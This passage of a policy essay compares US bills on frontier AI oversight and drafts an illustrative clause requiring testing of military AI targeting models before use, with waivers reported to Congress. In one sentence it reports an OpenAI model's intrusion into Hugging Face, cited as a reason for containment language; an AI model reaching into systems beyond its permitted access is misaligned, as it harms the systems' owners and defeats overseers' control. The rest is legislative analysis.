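|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | A duty to undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Running the evaluations; deciding when a model is dangerous enough to block | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | No release of an advanced model without approval | Whether to approve each model | Independent verification organizations |
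| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions; evaluators inside companies | The safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and the level of human oversight | Government evaluators |

FRONTIER delegates the least power over what companies must achieve, because it sets no safety standard for a regulator to fill in. The version Obernolte introduced in July gave companies more detailed duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (summaries of a model's abilities and limits), risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, all scaled to the size of the developer. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised bill.

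MONITOR is simpler for the public to follow, since a model either has approval or does not. Its success would depend on the test for approval, because a regulator who had to approve any model not proved dangerous would behave very differently from one who had to find it safe first. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least give companies and Congress a rule to hold the administration to.

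The SAFE AI Act delegates the most power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. The power is deliberately open-ended because there is no agreed unit for measuring how fast capabilities grow. The Act's sponsors call it "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

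Courts would scrutinize these delegations more closely than military ones, because the bills regulate private conduct and the affected companies can afford to sue. Clear statutory language on blocking models would help the government answer a major questions argument. The limits on growth are more vulnerable to challenge. Under *Consumers' Research*, Congress would need to state the policy behind them and the boundaries of the regulator's power. For instance, it could provide that a limit may apply only where an evaluation has found a specific danger, and only until the company has dealt with it.

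Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Until then, the Secretary would hold the bluntest power in the bill with none of the detailed standards to guide it. A company that releases a new model every four months would release four or five in those 18 months. The administration moves faster without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

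The debate has focused on what companies must tell the regulator. Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE outline mentions reports from the regulator to Congress. That omission matters most when the regulator doesn't intervene. A company whose model the government blocks will quickly complain to its senators. But if the regulator approves a model over its own evaluators' objections, the evaluators may be the only people who both know and have an interest in complaining. Each bill could require the regulator to notify Congress within a few days of any such approval and to report yearly counts of approvals, refusals and emergency orders.

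Passage became more likely with the election but remains uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, a month before the Congress ends. Its sponsors and those of the other two bills will have to reintroduce them in January.

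### Redrafting a clause on model assessment

These tools could be applied to section 1533 of the FY26 NDAA, which lets a Pentagon team decide how to assess AI models and lets units keep using models that fail. The clause below is an illustration that no member of Congress has proposed. It combines independent testing, periodic revision, and a minimum standard that can be waived if the waiver is reported.

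> (1) No member of the armed forces may use an artificial intelligence model to name or rank targets in military operations until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has tested that version of the model and found its error rate to be within the limit set under paragraph (2).
>
> (2) The Secretary shall set an error rate limit for each kind of target, and shall revise the limits and the tests at least once a year.
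>
> (3) The Deputy Secretary may waive paragraph (1) for up to 90 days. A waiver takes effect when the congressional defense committees receive notice of it, with the reason and any test results. An extension counts as a new waiver.

Congress would decide which use is dangerous, who does the testing and what happens after a failure. The department would still choose the tests and the numerical thresholds, and could tighten or relax them every year.

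Suppose that targeting model A passes its test on May 3, 2027, and its developer releases a successor, B, a month later. B finds more missile launchers than A but is worse at telling them from farm trucks. The limit for confusing the two is 2 percent.

| Date | Under section 1533 | Under the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2027 | Units may switch to B at once | Units keep using A while testers examine B |
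| June 10 | No duty to have tested B | Testers find that B mistakes 4 percent of farm trucks for launchers |
| June 11 | No duty to tell Congress | Units stay with A, or the deputy secretary signs a waiver and the committees get the test results that day |
| September 9 | No duty to tell Congress | The waiver ends, or the committees get a second notice |
| January 1, 2028 | The first assessments are due, perhaps of a model that has replaced B | Testers have examined every version in use, except under a waiver |

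Testing could plausibly take a week only if testers use recorded video. To be 95 percent confident that an error rate is below 2 percent, they need about 150 error-free trials, or more if any errors occur. A computer can run 150 recorded scenes in minutes. Flying 150 live missions would take months, so testers would have to reserve live trials for new kinds of terrain or weapon.

The clause also has weaknesses that the timeline does not show. If a supplier adjusts its model every week, each adjustment creates a new "version", and a testing office with a few dozen civilians would fall behind within a month. A change plan like the FDA's would fix much of this, because the Director could approve a range of small updates in advance and reserve full tests for replacements like B. The department would also need contracts that require suppliers to disclose every change.

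The gap around "name or rank targets" would be harder to close. An analyst who asks a general-purpose model to summarize a week of intercepted messages has not asked it for a target, even if an officer later picks one from the summary. A wider phrase such as "inform the selection of targets" would cover that case, but it would also cover much ordinary office software. And no test would catch an error like the one that reportedly led to the strike on the Iranian girls' school if the testers' records carried the same outdated label.

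### The case against writing more into law

Definitions become outdated, and the frontier AI bills give opponents of detailed statutes recent evidence of this. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that a month after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on keeping models contained. The bill did not address incidents like the OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face. If it had already been law, Subramanyam would have needed a new bill to make the change.

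Drafters can reduce the damage by defining what a system does without specifying its technology. A definition such as "name or rank targets" would have made sense in 2018, before language models, and it still does. But it may fail within a few years if commanders give a goal to a group of AI agents that carry out an operation without ever producing a list of targets. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes an earlier proposal with Obernolte in which Congress itself defines terms such as "critical safety incident" and "frontier model". A middle course would let the regulator widen such a definition by rule but require an act of Congress to narrow it.

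A second objection is that notices pile up unread. The Pentagon already received 1,429 new reporting requirements in a single year, and a committee notified of every model update would soon stop reading the notices. The illustrated clause requires a notice only when the department departs from the standard, which might happen a few times a year. The department should also confirm the total once a year, even when it is zero, so that aides can tell a quiet year from one in which officials forgot to report. If waivers became common enough for the notices to overwhelm the staff, that would suggest that the limits were wrong or that nobody was taking them seriously.

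The most serious objection is that an enemy could install a better targeting model on the day of its release while US forces are still testing theirs. That could give the enemy a week's advantage, which can matter in a war against drones. Under the illustrated clause, the deputy secretary can remove the delay with a signature and a same-day notice. But officials may hesitate to sign something that a hostile committee will read, and troops would then keep using the older model. Nobody has measured how often such caution leads to deaths, or how often it prevents them by keeping a bad model out of use.

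Congress allowed for this in the law on firing at armored vehicles, which lets the president suspend the requirement in time of war or mobilization. The same exception would be risky for AI. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran with no declaration of war, and government lawyers would decide whether such a campaign counted as a time of war. A 90-day waiver would give commanders nearly the same freedom, and the committees would know when it began and when it was due to end.
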